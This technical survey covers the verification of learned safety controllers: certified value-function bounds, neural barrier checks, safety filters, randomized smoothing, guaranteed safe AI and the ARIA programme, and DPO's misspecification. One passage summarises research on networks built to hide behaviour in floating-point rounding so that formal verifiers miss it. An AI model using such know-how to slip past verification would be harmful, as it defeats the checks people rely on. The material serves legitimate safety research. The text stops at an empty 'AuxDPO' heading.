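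Shrinking the cone's radius to a tenth makes its sides ten times as steep but its area a hundred times smaller, so the average training residual falls even further, to below 0.003. Only about one random sample in 127,000 lands inside the cone, and the label at its center is still false.

A residual that is small everywhere can also cause false labels if it always has the same sign. Suppose the network has learned the exact solution for brakes one-ninth stronger than the robot's, which is x − 0.45v² when there is time to stop. Its residual is 0.1v, so at most 0.4. At 4 m/s and 7.5 m from the wall, the network gives a value of 0.3 and labels the state safe, but the robot needs 8 m to stop. The value is 0.8 too high because the residual accumulates over the stop. Integrating a tenth of the speed over time gives a tenth of the 8 m traveled.

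### The ε-level set

A bound on the worst-case error repairs the labels. Suppose |V̂(s) − V(s)| ≤ ε in every state. If V̂(s) ≥ ε, then

V(s) ≥ V̂(s) − ε ≥ 0,

so the robot can avoid danger from s. The set where V̂ ≥ ε therefore lies inside the true safe set. In the example with overestimated brakes, ε is 0.8, and the state with a learned value of 0.3 no longer counts as safe.

The repair reduces performance somewhat. The certified set keeps every state with a true value of at least 2ε, but it may lose states with true values between 0 and 2ε. With ε = 0.8 m, the robot may have to keep up to 1.6 m more clearance than it needs.

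Nobody can measure ε directly, since V is unknown, but Solanki and colleagues relate it to quantities that one can compute from the network. If the residual is at most ε₂ at every state and time, and the error at time T is at most ε₁, then the error at time t is at most

ε = ε₁ + ε₂(T − t).

The residual can shift the value by at most ε₂ per second, so the total shift is at most ε₂ times the remaining time. In the braking example with 4 seconds left, this bound is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, twice the actual error.

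### Right label, wrong action

A robot can crash even from a state that V̂ correctly labels safe, because it takes its actions from the gradient of V̂. Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control* that the policy derived from a learned function can fail from a state that the function labels safe. They raise the safety threshold to exclude such states, and estimate from samples how far to raise it.

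An accurate value function can still produce this failure. Adding a ripple of 0.05·sin(100v) to the exact V changes no value by more than 0.05, but it changes the slope with respect to speed by as much as 5. When the robot is 5 m from the wall and moving at about 3.02 m/s, it could still stop with roughly 0.4 m to spare, and V̂ is well above ε = 0.05. But following the rippled gradient means accelerating slightly below 3.02 m/s and braking slightly above it, so the robot holds its speed and hits the wall.

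Bounding the residual everywhere also closes this gap. Suppose again that ε₂ bounds the residual and ε₁ the error at time T, and that the robot follows the gradient of V̂. Along its path, V̂ falls by at most ε₂ per second. At any fixed position, V̂ also falls by at most ε₂ per second until time T, when it is within ε₁ of g. At each time s, V̂ is therefore at most g + ε₁ + ε₂(T − s). Together, these bounds imply that the margin g along the path never drops below the value of V̂ at the starting time t minus (ε₁ + ε₂(T − t)).

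So if V̂ ≥ ε at the start, with the same ε as before, the robot stays safe under the actions computed from the network. The argument assumes the robot can update its action continuously and its path stays in the region where the bounds hold. The rippled function fails the test because its residual reaches about 3 near the speed at which the robot gets stuck.

### Certification with a solver

Solanki and colleagues (2025) use dReal, a *satisfiability solver*, to bound the residual at every state and time. A satisfiability solver either finds values for the variables that make a formula true or proves that none exist. Here the formula is true if the residual violates the bound at some state and time in the region. dReal allows a small numerical tolerance, so a violation it reports may be spurious, but if it finds none, the bound holds.

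The method, CARe, alternates between training and checking. Its training loss includes the largest error in each batch as well as the average. Once the sampled errors are low enough, dReal looks for a counterexample. If it finds one, training resumes with 10% of the samples drawn near that point.

Solanki and colleagues demonstrated the loop on a double integrator, a system with a position and velocity whose input sets the acceleration, much like the braking robot. The network had one hidden layer of 16 neurons. dReal certified an error bound of ε = 0.30 in 1,367 seconds but found a counterexample to 0.27 within 22 seconds. After the network was retrained for three minutes, dReal certified 0.27, and then 0.243 after another 5,537 seconds. It rejected 0.2187, and further training could not reach that bound.

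An error of 0.243 is substantial in this example. The starting set is the disc where x₁² + x₂² is at most 0.5, and raising that bound by 0.243 would increase the disc's radius from 0.71 to 0.86. The paper's figure caption instead gives a radius of 0.25, which the same shift would more than double.

*Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to value functions that an agent learns by acting. It discounts costs at a rate λ, which gives two ways to bound the error. The first uses the contraction argument for tables. If a single exact update changes the learned function by at most ς, the function is within ς/(1−γ) of the true one, where γ is the discount factor per time step. With λ = 1 and the paper's time step of 0.05 seconds, 1/(1−γ) is about 20.5. The second divides the residual of the continuous-time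 equation by λ. At the same λ, a residual of at most 0.1 should give an error of at most 0.1, provided the initial error is no larger.

They used the second way for another double integrator, with a network that had two hidden layers of 40 neurons. dReal proved that the residual was at most 0.1 over a box from −2.5 to 2.5 in both position and velocity. A separate numerical solution on the same box differed from the network by about 0.01.

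This residual bound seems to need a further condition at the edge of the box before it gives an error bound. Suppose the state drifts to the right at speed 1 and all costs are zero, so the true value is zero everywhere. Inside a box, the function C·exp(λx) satisfies the discounted equation exactly for any C, so its residual is zero but its error can be arbitrarily large. The residual inside the box does not determine what happens on paths after they exit, and a double integrator exits when it is at the right edge with positive velocity.

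The exact-update method explicitly assumes that no path leaves the region within one step, but the method used in the experiment has no such condition. CARe's fixed end time T limits the problem, because the bound holds for any state whose paths all stay in the region until T.

If the target in this experiment is a hazard, the error bound also cannot show that any state is safe, though it can identify some dangerous ones. The cost is negative in a target band and zero elsewhere, so the true value lies between −0.5 and 0, and it is negative exactly where the system can reach the target. A learned value below −0.1 proves that the system can reach the target. Proving that it cannot would require a learned value above 0.1, which is impossible because the true value is at most 0 and the error is at most 0.1.

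### Verified barrier networks

The verifier only has to check that a barrier network satisfies the barrier conditions, without comparing it to an unknown true function. Earlier work checked these conditions with solvers such as dReal, which could handle only small networks. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues replaced the solver with simpler approximations whose direction of error is known.

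The algorithm divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles when there are two state variables. Over each one, it computes linear functions that lie above and below the network, its gradient and the system's dynamics. It uses these to build a linear lower bound on the left side of the barrier inequality. A linear function takes its smallest value over a triangle at a corner, so checking the corners is enough. If the lower bound is never negative, the condition holds throughout the triangle. If the corresponding upper bound is negative at a point with B ≥ 0, that point is a counterexample. Otherwise the algorithm splits the triangle along its longest edge and repeats the check on both halves.

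On four benchmarks that both methods attempted, dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds on two and timed out on the other two. The new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on the first two, and 25 and 145 seconds on the others. The last of these used a network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. On the hardest benchmark, the new method took 36 minutes and used about three million regions, running on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory.

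| Method | System | Time for the check | What the check established | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARe, Solanki and colleagues, 2025 | Double integrator, 2 state variables plus time | 1,367 to 5,537 s per successful check | Value error of at most 0.243; no volume reported | Known dynamics; paths stay in the checked region |
| Extension to reinforcement learning, Solanki and colleagues, 2026 | Double integrator, 2 state variables | Not reported | Residual of at most 0.1 on a 5 × 5 box | Known dynamics; a formula for the best action; a condition at the edge of the box |
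| Linear bounds, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025 | Six benchmarks, including a 2D control task and a cart-pole | 1.7 to 2,147 s | Barrier conditions on 100% of the state space | Known dynamics in which the action enters linearly |

The 100% in the last row is the share of the state space where the verifier confirmed the conditions, not the size of the safe set. A network that outputs −1 everywhere would also score 100%, because the inequality applies only where B ≥ 0, but it would certify no state as safe. A useful barrier function must therefore pass the check and have a large non-negative set. Wang trained for both by using a loss that favors large safe sets and adding training data from regions where the verifier could not confirm the conditions. On a nonlinear system, this gave a larger certified safe set than earlier neural barrier functions.

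Linear bounds can fail to confirm a valid function until the regions become very small. Exact checks are possible for ReLU networks, which are linear on each of many small pieces. According to *SEEV*, by Zhang, Gao and Qin (2024), these checks have to enumerate all the pieces near the safety boundary, which takes a lot of computation. *SEEV* therefore adds a term to the training loss that reduces the number of pieces there. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for validity, so its algorithm can show either that a network is valid or that it is invalid.

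All these methods need more computation as the number of state variables grows. Halving the width of every region along each axis multiplies the number of regions by 4 in two dimensions and by about a million in twenty. Adaptive splitting reduces the number by keeping regions large where the conditions hold by a wide margin, but it still needs small regions along the boundary of the safe set.

### Filters that override unsafe actions

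A *safety filter* checks each action that a policy proposes and replaces it if it would lead out of the safe set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with a perfect filter does not limit how good the policy can become in the long run, contrary to what many researchers thought.

They require the probability of ever failing to be exactly zero, which is stricter than a CMDP's limit on expected cost. Let Ω* be the largest set of safe states in which the agent can remain forever. A *perfect filter* replaces every action that might lead out of Ω* with one that keeps the agent inside it, and leaves all other actions unchanged. For the braking robot, it would allow any driving that keeps x at or above v²/2.

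The theorem has three parts. Every policy that runs through the filter stays in Ω*, even early in training. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with bounded rewards also converges with the filter in place. And if a policy's reward is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, then running that policy through the same filter gives a reward within ε of that of the best policy that never fails.

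The last part holds because running any policy through the filter produces a safe policy with the same reward, and any safe policy passes through the filter unchanged, so it earns the same reward as before. The best reward in the filtered environment therefore equals that of the best safe policy in the original environment, though an unsafe policy may still earn more there. The theorem does not limit how long training takes.

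The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every episode starts in Ω*, and that the environment does not change over time. If a filter is too strict but exact for a smaller set in which the agent can also remain forever, the same argument shows that the agent is safe and can match the best policy that stays in that set. The barrier x − v² would give such a filter, and the robot would drive more slowly near walls. But if a filter lets the agent leave Ω*, no action can guarantee safety afterward, and the safety and optimality claims both fail. Training for reward can draw a policy toward such errors, as it can toward errors in a cost estimate.

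Oh and colleagues tested a simulated car in two Safety Gymnasium tasks, one with a goal among pillars and one with a circular track inside a square wall. They could not use a perfect filter because exact dynamic programming does not scale beyond about six continuous state variables, and the benchmark provides more than 40 observations. Instead, they used reinforcement learning to train a safety value function and a fallback policy meant to avoid failure, and built two filters from them.

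The *value-based filter* allows an action if the learned value function classifies it as safe. Violations still occurred during training, which Oh and colleagues attribute to the network's approximation error, so the filter did not guarantee safety. It did have fewer violations than CPO or an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm whose episodes ended at the first violation.

The *rollout-based filter* had no violations in either task across five random seeds. At each step, it simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy. It allows the action only if the simulated car reaches a known safe state within a fixed number of steps, and otherwise it uses the fallback. In these tasks, a stopped car is safe because the walls and pillars do not move.

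The network's accuracy affects which actions this filter allows, but the car's safety does not depend on it. The filter allows an action only after simulating a safe way to stop afterward. If it rejects the next action, the car can follow that stopping maneuver. A poorly trained fallback policy would fail more of these simulated tests, so the filter would reject more actions and the car would earn less reward, but it would not crash. This holds only if the car starts with a safe way to stop and the simulation matches its actual motion.

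The zero-violation result is therefore evidence for this simulation check rather than for the learned value function. It also does not test the theorem's claim about performance, which requires a filter that never rejects a safe action. Policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the final reward of both baselines, and the rollout-based filter did clearly better than the rest on the circular track. But the best reward a safe policy could earn in these tasks is unknown, so the experiments cannot show how much the approximate filters lower reward. In a warehouse where people walk around, stopping would no longer be a known safe state, so the rollout-based filter would need a different one.

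## Proofs about a model, an extracted policy or exact arithmetic

The rollout-based filter keeps a car safe only if the simulated car moves like the real one. Formal proofs about neural networks have similar conditions. A correct proof can be about something other than the system that runs, such as a model of the environment, a simpler copy of the policy, an average that nobody can compute, or a network evaluated in exact arithmetic.

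### What a verifier proves

*Formal verification* of a neural network means proving that its output meets a requirement for every input in a given set. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a search for a counterexample. The user supplies a condition P on the inputs and a description Q of unwanted outputs, and the verifier searches for an input x that meets P and whose output N(x) meets Q. For the warehouse robot, P might say that there is a wall half a meter ahead, and Q that the network outputs the command to drive forward. If no such input exists, the network never outputs that command in that situation. The problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

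A verifier is *sound* if every property it declares true is true, and *complete* if it declares every true property true. Either is easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A program that searches for a counterexample and answers "true" if it finds none is complete, as Szász and colleagues point out, but it wrongly answers "true" whenever the search misses one. Safety depends on soundness, while an incomplete verifier only leaves some safe networks unproven.

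Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents to steer around obstacles in a simple two-dimensional world and picked the best five. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs for which each of them would act unsafely. Both results can hold because a policy that crashes in 0.3% of trials has a 74% chance of completing 100 without a crash. The agent might also never encounter the inputs that the verifier found, because the search covers every input that meets P, including any the agent can't reach.

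### A controller verified against a learned model

The vehicle safety proofs by Wu and colleagues rely on a neural-network model of how the vehicle moves. For each of the first K steps, their verifier computes a region that contains every state the model could be in and checks that it includes no unsafe state. They train the controller on gradually longer horizons and allow different controllers for different starting states. This let them verify horizons up to ten times as long as earlier methods could.

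They justify the network model by saying that such networks can represent many known systems exactly or approximately. If the representation is only approximate, the difference between the model and the vehicle can grow at every step.

Suppose that one step of the model is within ε of the true motion in every state. Suppose also that one step of the model under the controller multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L. Let eₖ be the distance between the real and predicted states after k steps. The next step multiplies this distance by at most L and adds at most ε, so

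eₖ₊₁ ≤ L eₖ + ε.

If the prediction starts from the true state, the error after K steps is at most

ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴷ⁻¹).

For a drone that needs 50 steps to get through the obstacles, with a one-step error of 1 mm, this bound is 5 cm if L = 1. If L = 0.9, the controller steers the drone back toward its planned path, so earlier errors shrink and the bound is about 1 cm. If L = 1.1, the bound is 1.16 m, enough for the real drone to hit an obstacle that the model drone clears easily.

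The verifier can allow for this error by enlarging the predicted region by ε in every direction at each step. The proof then covers every drone whose motion at each step stays within ε of the model's prediction. But if L is well above 1, the enlarged regions soon overlap the obstacles, and the verifier can no longer confirm safety.

ε must also be a true bound on the largest error in any state the drone could reach. A small average error on test data does not guarantee this, as Berner and colleagues' experiments showed. Engineers who know the drone's mechanics may be able to derive ε from physical limits on wind and motor response. For a model trained only on flight data, they would have to assume a value.

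### A decision tree that copies a network

Simple policies are easier to verify than neural networks. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) therefore trains a network, then fits a decision tree to it. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of tests, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle.

The VIPER method first lets the network play and fits a tree to its actions. In later rounds the tree plays, the network labels each state with the action it would have taken, and VIPER fits a new tree to all the data so far. The training data therefore include the states that the trees visit. VIPER also gives more weight to states where the worst action would lose a lot of reward, which lets a small tree get the critical decisions right.

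Bastani and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward this kind of copying can lose, but the proof requires a learning procedure that does not exist for decision trees, so VIPER uses a standard tree-fitting heuristic instead. This does not affect the safety proofs, because they apply to the finished tree, however VIPER found it.

One test was a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The network and a tree with 31 nodes both played perfectly in testing. The ball and paddle follow simple known rules, so a solver could check the tree for every allowed starting state. It found a case near the edge of the screen where the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. After Bastani and colleagues either added a decision at the top of the tree or lengthened the paddle, the solver proved that the tree never loses.

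The original network had a perfect record and did not fail in this case, so copying it introduced the failure. Bastani and colleagues say they cannot know whether the network fails in other cases. Their proof covers only the repaired tree, so an engineer who deployed the network instead would have no guarantee. Even if the two chose the same action in 99.9% of states, they might differ in states where a wrong action causes a failure.

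Deploying the tree can reduce performance. On a simulated running robot, a 9,757-node tree scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. Part of this loss may be avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not make the best trade-off between size and performance.

Even when the tree is deployed, the proof may depend on a simplified environment. Bastani and colleagues also verified a tree that balances a pole on a moving cart, but their proof used a linear approximation of the motion and covered only the first ten time steps. The approximation is good while the pole is nearly upright, but the proof does not bound the approximation's error. For the original Atari version of Pong, they had no model of the game's rules, so they could only check whether small changes in the state would change the tree's action.

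### Certificates for an average over noise

An attacker can often make a network misclassify an image with a change too small for a person to notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain a guarantee against this by replacing the original network f with a *smoothed classifier* g. This classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image and returns the class that f would choose most often over all possible noise.

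Suppose that f chooses the most likely class with probability at least p_A, and each other class with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same answer for every image within a distance

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The distance is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. If all the remaining probability could belong to one other class, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, R is 0.64, which is less than the distance of 1 from changing a single pixel from black to white.

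The proof is based on the network that is easiest to attack among all those with the same p_A, which is one whose two classes meet at a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change δ. For that network, the change lowers the probability of the top class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The theorem assumes nothing about f. A poorly trained network will have a smaller certified radius, but the certificate remains valid. Cohen and colleagues could therefore certify networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when no other certified defense could handle networks of that size. Their smoothed classifier was correct on 67% of test images without an attack, and correct with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49%.

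But nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, because that would require averaging over infinitely many noisy images. The certification procedure estimates the top class from 100 noisy copies, then runs f on 100,000 new ones. In place of the observed frequency, it uses a lower confidence bound, which has a probability of at most α = 0.001 of exceeding p_A. If the top class appears 90,000 times, the lower bound is about 0.897, and the radius in the example falls only from 0.64 to 0.63.

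The correction matters more when f almost always gives the same answer. Even if all n noisy copies receive the same class, the lower confidence bound on p_A is only α^(1/n), so the certified radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). This limit is 3.8σ for 100,000 copies and 4.3σ for a million.

Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a set of 10,000 images could have up to ten false certificates on average. This chance comes from the random noise rather than the choice of image, so the 0.1% limit applies even to an unusual image, unlike an average error rate over test images.

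The deployed classifier also has to sample noisy copies of its input. Cohen and colleagues used as few as 100 per prediction, which took 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. The classifier abstains if the vote is too close. It returns a class other than g's answer with probability at most α, as before, but an attacker who stays within the certified radius can make it abstain by bringing the vote close to even. On ordinary test images, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

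A developer who removed the abstentions and always returned the majority class would lose this guarantee. If f chooses the correct one of two classes with probability 0.51, a vote over 100 noisy copies of the image favors the wrong class about 38% of the time. A single run of f on the original image, without noise, has no certificate.

### Networks in real and rounded arithmetic

Most verifiers prove statements about a network computed with exact real numbers, but computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, computing 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0, because the numbers that the format can represent near 100 million are 8 apart. Doing the subtraction first gives the correct result, 1.

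A network adds up many products in each layer, and the order of these additions depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes together. On some systems the order varies from run to run.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find cases in which two verifiers gave false assurances. They wrote that research on network verification had paid too little attention to the problem. Szász and colleagues later tested eight verifiers on networks built to behave differently depending on the arithmetic, and every verifier missed hidden behavior in at least some of the networks.

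Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because it would only describe the real-number network more precisely. Szász and colleagues show that a standard method, which tracks upper and lower bounds through the network, is sound for the deployed network if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the hardware. The method has no such guarantee when the order is unknown or random. They suspect that finding the order that produces the most extreme result is NP-hard.

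For an ordinary network, a safety margin may be enough to account for rounding error. When n numbers are added in any order, the rounding error is at most about (n−1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, that is 0.006. A verifier could widen its bounds by this amount at every sum and carry the wider bounds through the later layers. For 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000, the formula gives 24, which covers the actual error of 1. A network with behavior hidden in such sums would probably fail the check. This approach assumes that the precision is known and that the hardware changes only the order of the additions.

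In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that a proof's conclusions are completely irrelevant if it treats floating-point numbers as real numbers. That view is reasonable for a network from an untrusted source, but too strong for one whose verified margin is larger than any possible rounding error.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The guaranteed safe AI proposal from Dalrymple and colleagues would extend formal proofs to much more general systems. Its world model plays the same role as the drone model, so a proof applies to the real system only if the world model is accurate.

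Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they could provide. A trained black-box simulator is at Level 1 of 5. At Level 3, human experts have fully audited the model. At Level 4, there is a proof that the model is a *sound abstraction* of the laws of physics, meaning it allows for everything that could physically happen. A safety proof about such a model also holds for the real system, just as the drone proof does when the verifier enlarges each region by a correct ε.

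They do not think anyone needs to predict human behavior accurately. The model can instead specify a set of possible behaviors, and the verifier then has to prove safety for every one of them. Choosing the set is difficult. If it includes everything people in a warehouse could physically do, the robot may have to stand still, but if it leaves out a child running between the shelves, the proof does not cover that case.

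The main objection is that no adequate model exists for open-ended settings. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of Mars missions' risk of failure to software.

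Biology is harder still. Dickson says that proving an arbitrary DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. He adds that even a perfect model would need detailed data about the body's starting state, which nobody can collect. Hatfield-Dodds makes the related point that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

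Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. This keeps the guarantee accurate but may make it weak. By their formula (1−ε)ⁿ, a 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps requires the chance of a model error to be at most 0.001% per step, and that bound needs its own justification.

They also argue that an AI system could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a planner can choose plans that work despite its ignorance and has to predict only the consequences of those plans, while a verifier has to account for everything the system might cause. The planner's knowledge might also be spread across billions of network weights in a form that no one can audit.

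Their more practical answers limit how much a proof has to cover. In their example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold while the car drives. If they do not, a backup system takes over and keeps to a smaller set of safety rules. This directly addresses false assumptions in a guarantee, but the monitor has to detect the problem in time, and the backup has to be safe in a situation that the main model did not cover.

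They also suggest narrower goals, such as DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A comment on Dickson's post objects that he criticizes the goal of proving arbitrary DNA safe and ignores these narrower proposals. Checking each order against a list of known pathogens does not require simulating the human body, but the guarantee would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

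### Where Safeguarded AI stands in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a £59 million program to develop this kind of assurance. Dalrymple launched it and is now its technical advisor. Its aims in 2024 were to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that verify its safety.

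The program has since narrowed its goals. Its director, Nora Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, a program thesis from May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that AI has progressed faster than expected. The program therefore moved £18 million from training specialized AI models to building open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also canceled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first round will finish. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, and the program is due to end in late 2027.

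Formal proofs suit software better than warehouses or human bodies because a programming language's rules define what a program does. Ammann cites seL4, a verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by testers while running on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Even seL4's proof depends on the processor matching its model.

Ammann expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and says that people will then have to examine specifications and assumptions most carefully. Easier proofs would help with the verifier in Dalrymple and colleagues' scheme, but would not make the world model more accurate. When organizations share proofs, the recipient also needs good reason to believe that a proof "actually pertains to the system in question", which Ammann's thesis lists as an unsolved problem. Cryptographic methods could help show that a company is running the verified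 program, but engineers would still have to measure a drone to show that it moves as its model predicts.

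## Direct preference optimization as a projection of the true reward

The proofs in the previous section all need a written specification. Nobody can write one for a helpful answer to an arbitrary question, so developers train language models on human comparisons of responses.

The standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), has two stages. In the first, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model r to predict their choices. The usual assumption is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ with probability

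σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A reward difference of 1 means that people choose the better response 73% of the time. In the second stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to maximize E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), the objective of constrained alignment without the safety limit. This stage takes a lot of compute because the model has to keep generating responses for the reward model to score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that skips this stage by training the language model directly on the comparisons. The derivation of DPO starts from the exact solution of the second stage.

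### The step that needs every distribution

Without a safety limit, the closed-form policy from constrained alignment becomes

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Rewriting the objective in terms of π* gives, for each prompt,

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only if π equals π*. So π* is the best policy, provided that the policy may be any distribution over responses. Rafailov and colleagues state this condition in an appendix, where they assume "a general non-parametric policy class". If a network cannot represent π*, the equation still holds, but the best policy the network can represent is the one with the smallest divergence from π*.

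The rest is algebra. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so log Z(x) cancels. The optimal policy therefore predicts human choices without a reward model. DPO puts the trainable network π in place of π* and maximizes the probability of the choices people made. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the network's *implicit reward*.

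Rafailov and colleagues say that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms" and conclude that it works "without reinforcement learning or loss of generality". Their supporting theorem shows that for every reward function, some policy has an implicit reward that predicts the same preferences, as long as the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. The theorem is correct, but that policy is a distribution that a given network may be unable to represent.

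In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO worked well. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF with PPO. In a movie-review task with a known reward, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. These results don't test the equivalence, though, because two methods that solved the same problem exactly would have tied.

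### What DPO finds in a restricted class

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what DPO does when the policy cannot be any distribution. Each policy in the class has an implicit reward, so the class can express only a limited set of rewards. They prove that with unlimited comparisons, DPO finds the reward r in this set that minimizes

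Σ n(y, y′) d(p*(y, y′), p_r(y, y′)).

Here n(y, y′) is the number of comparisons between responses y and y′, p* is the true probability that people prefer y to y′, p_r is the probability that r implies, and d is the KL divergence between p* and p_r. DPO therefore projects the true reward onto the rewards the class can express, weighted by how often people compared each pair. If the class can express the true reward, every term can be zero, and DPO finds π* whatever the weights are. Otherwise, the policy it finds depends on the weights, as a least-squares fit of a value function does.

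RLHF with a correct reward model ends in a different projection, which finds the policy in the class with the smallest divergence from π*. This projection does not depend on how often people compared each pair. Unlike DPO, RLHF with a correct reward model also cannot lower the mean reward below the reference policy's. It scores each policy by its mean reward minus a penalty for diverging from the reference policy. The reference policy has no penalty, so its score is its mean reward. The best policy in the class scores at least as high after its penalty, so its mean reward must be at least as high.

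### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues show the difference using one prompt and three possible responses, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to (e^θ, e^−θ, 1). It starts at θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely. With β = 1, the implicit rewards are θ, −θ and 0, up to a constant. No value of θ reproduces the differences between the true rewards.

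If nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO fits the reward difference between those two. The true difference is 1 and the implicit one is θ, so θ = 1. In this class, raising the probability of response 1 lowers that of response 2, the best of the three, from 33% to 9%, and the mean reward falls from 2 to 1.85. If the comparisons are between responses 1 and 2 instead, the true difference is −1 and the implicit one is 2θ, so θ = −0.5 and the mean reward rises to 2.20. Exact RLHF in the same class gives θ ≈ −0.995 and a mean reward of 2.42.

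| Method and data | θ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Mean reward | Mean reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, responses 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| DPO, responses 1 and 2 | −0.5 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| DPO, responses 2 and 3 | −2 | 0.02, 0.87, 0.12 | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
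| Exact RLHF, same class | −0.995 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 2.42 | 2.15 |
| Exact RLHF, any distribution | none | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 2.58 | 2.31 |

The last column shows the objective that DPO and RLHF supposedly share. DPO trained only on comparisons of responses 2 and 3 gets a higher mean reward than RLHF, but at β = 1 the added penalty for moving farther from the reference policy exceeds the extra reward.

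All of these figures assume unlimited data and exact optimization, so more comparisons in the same proportions or a better training algorithm would not change them. The RLHF rows also assume that the reward model has learned the value of response 2, which requires some comparisons that include it. With unlimited data, a reward model that has a separate entry for each response can learn this value even if only one comparison in a million includes response 2. Those comparisons hardly affect DPO, because their weight in the projection is one in a million.

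DPO lowers the mean reward only when more than about 65% of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, assuming the other two pairs are equally common. The standard procedure samples both responses from the reference policy, which here would make all three pairs equally common. DPO would then fall short of RLHF but still improve on the reference policy. However, developers often reuse public comparisons of other models' responses and have little control over which pairs these include.

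### AuxDPO

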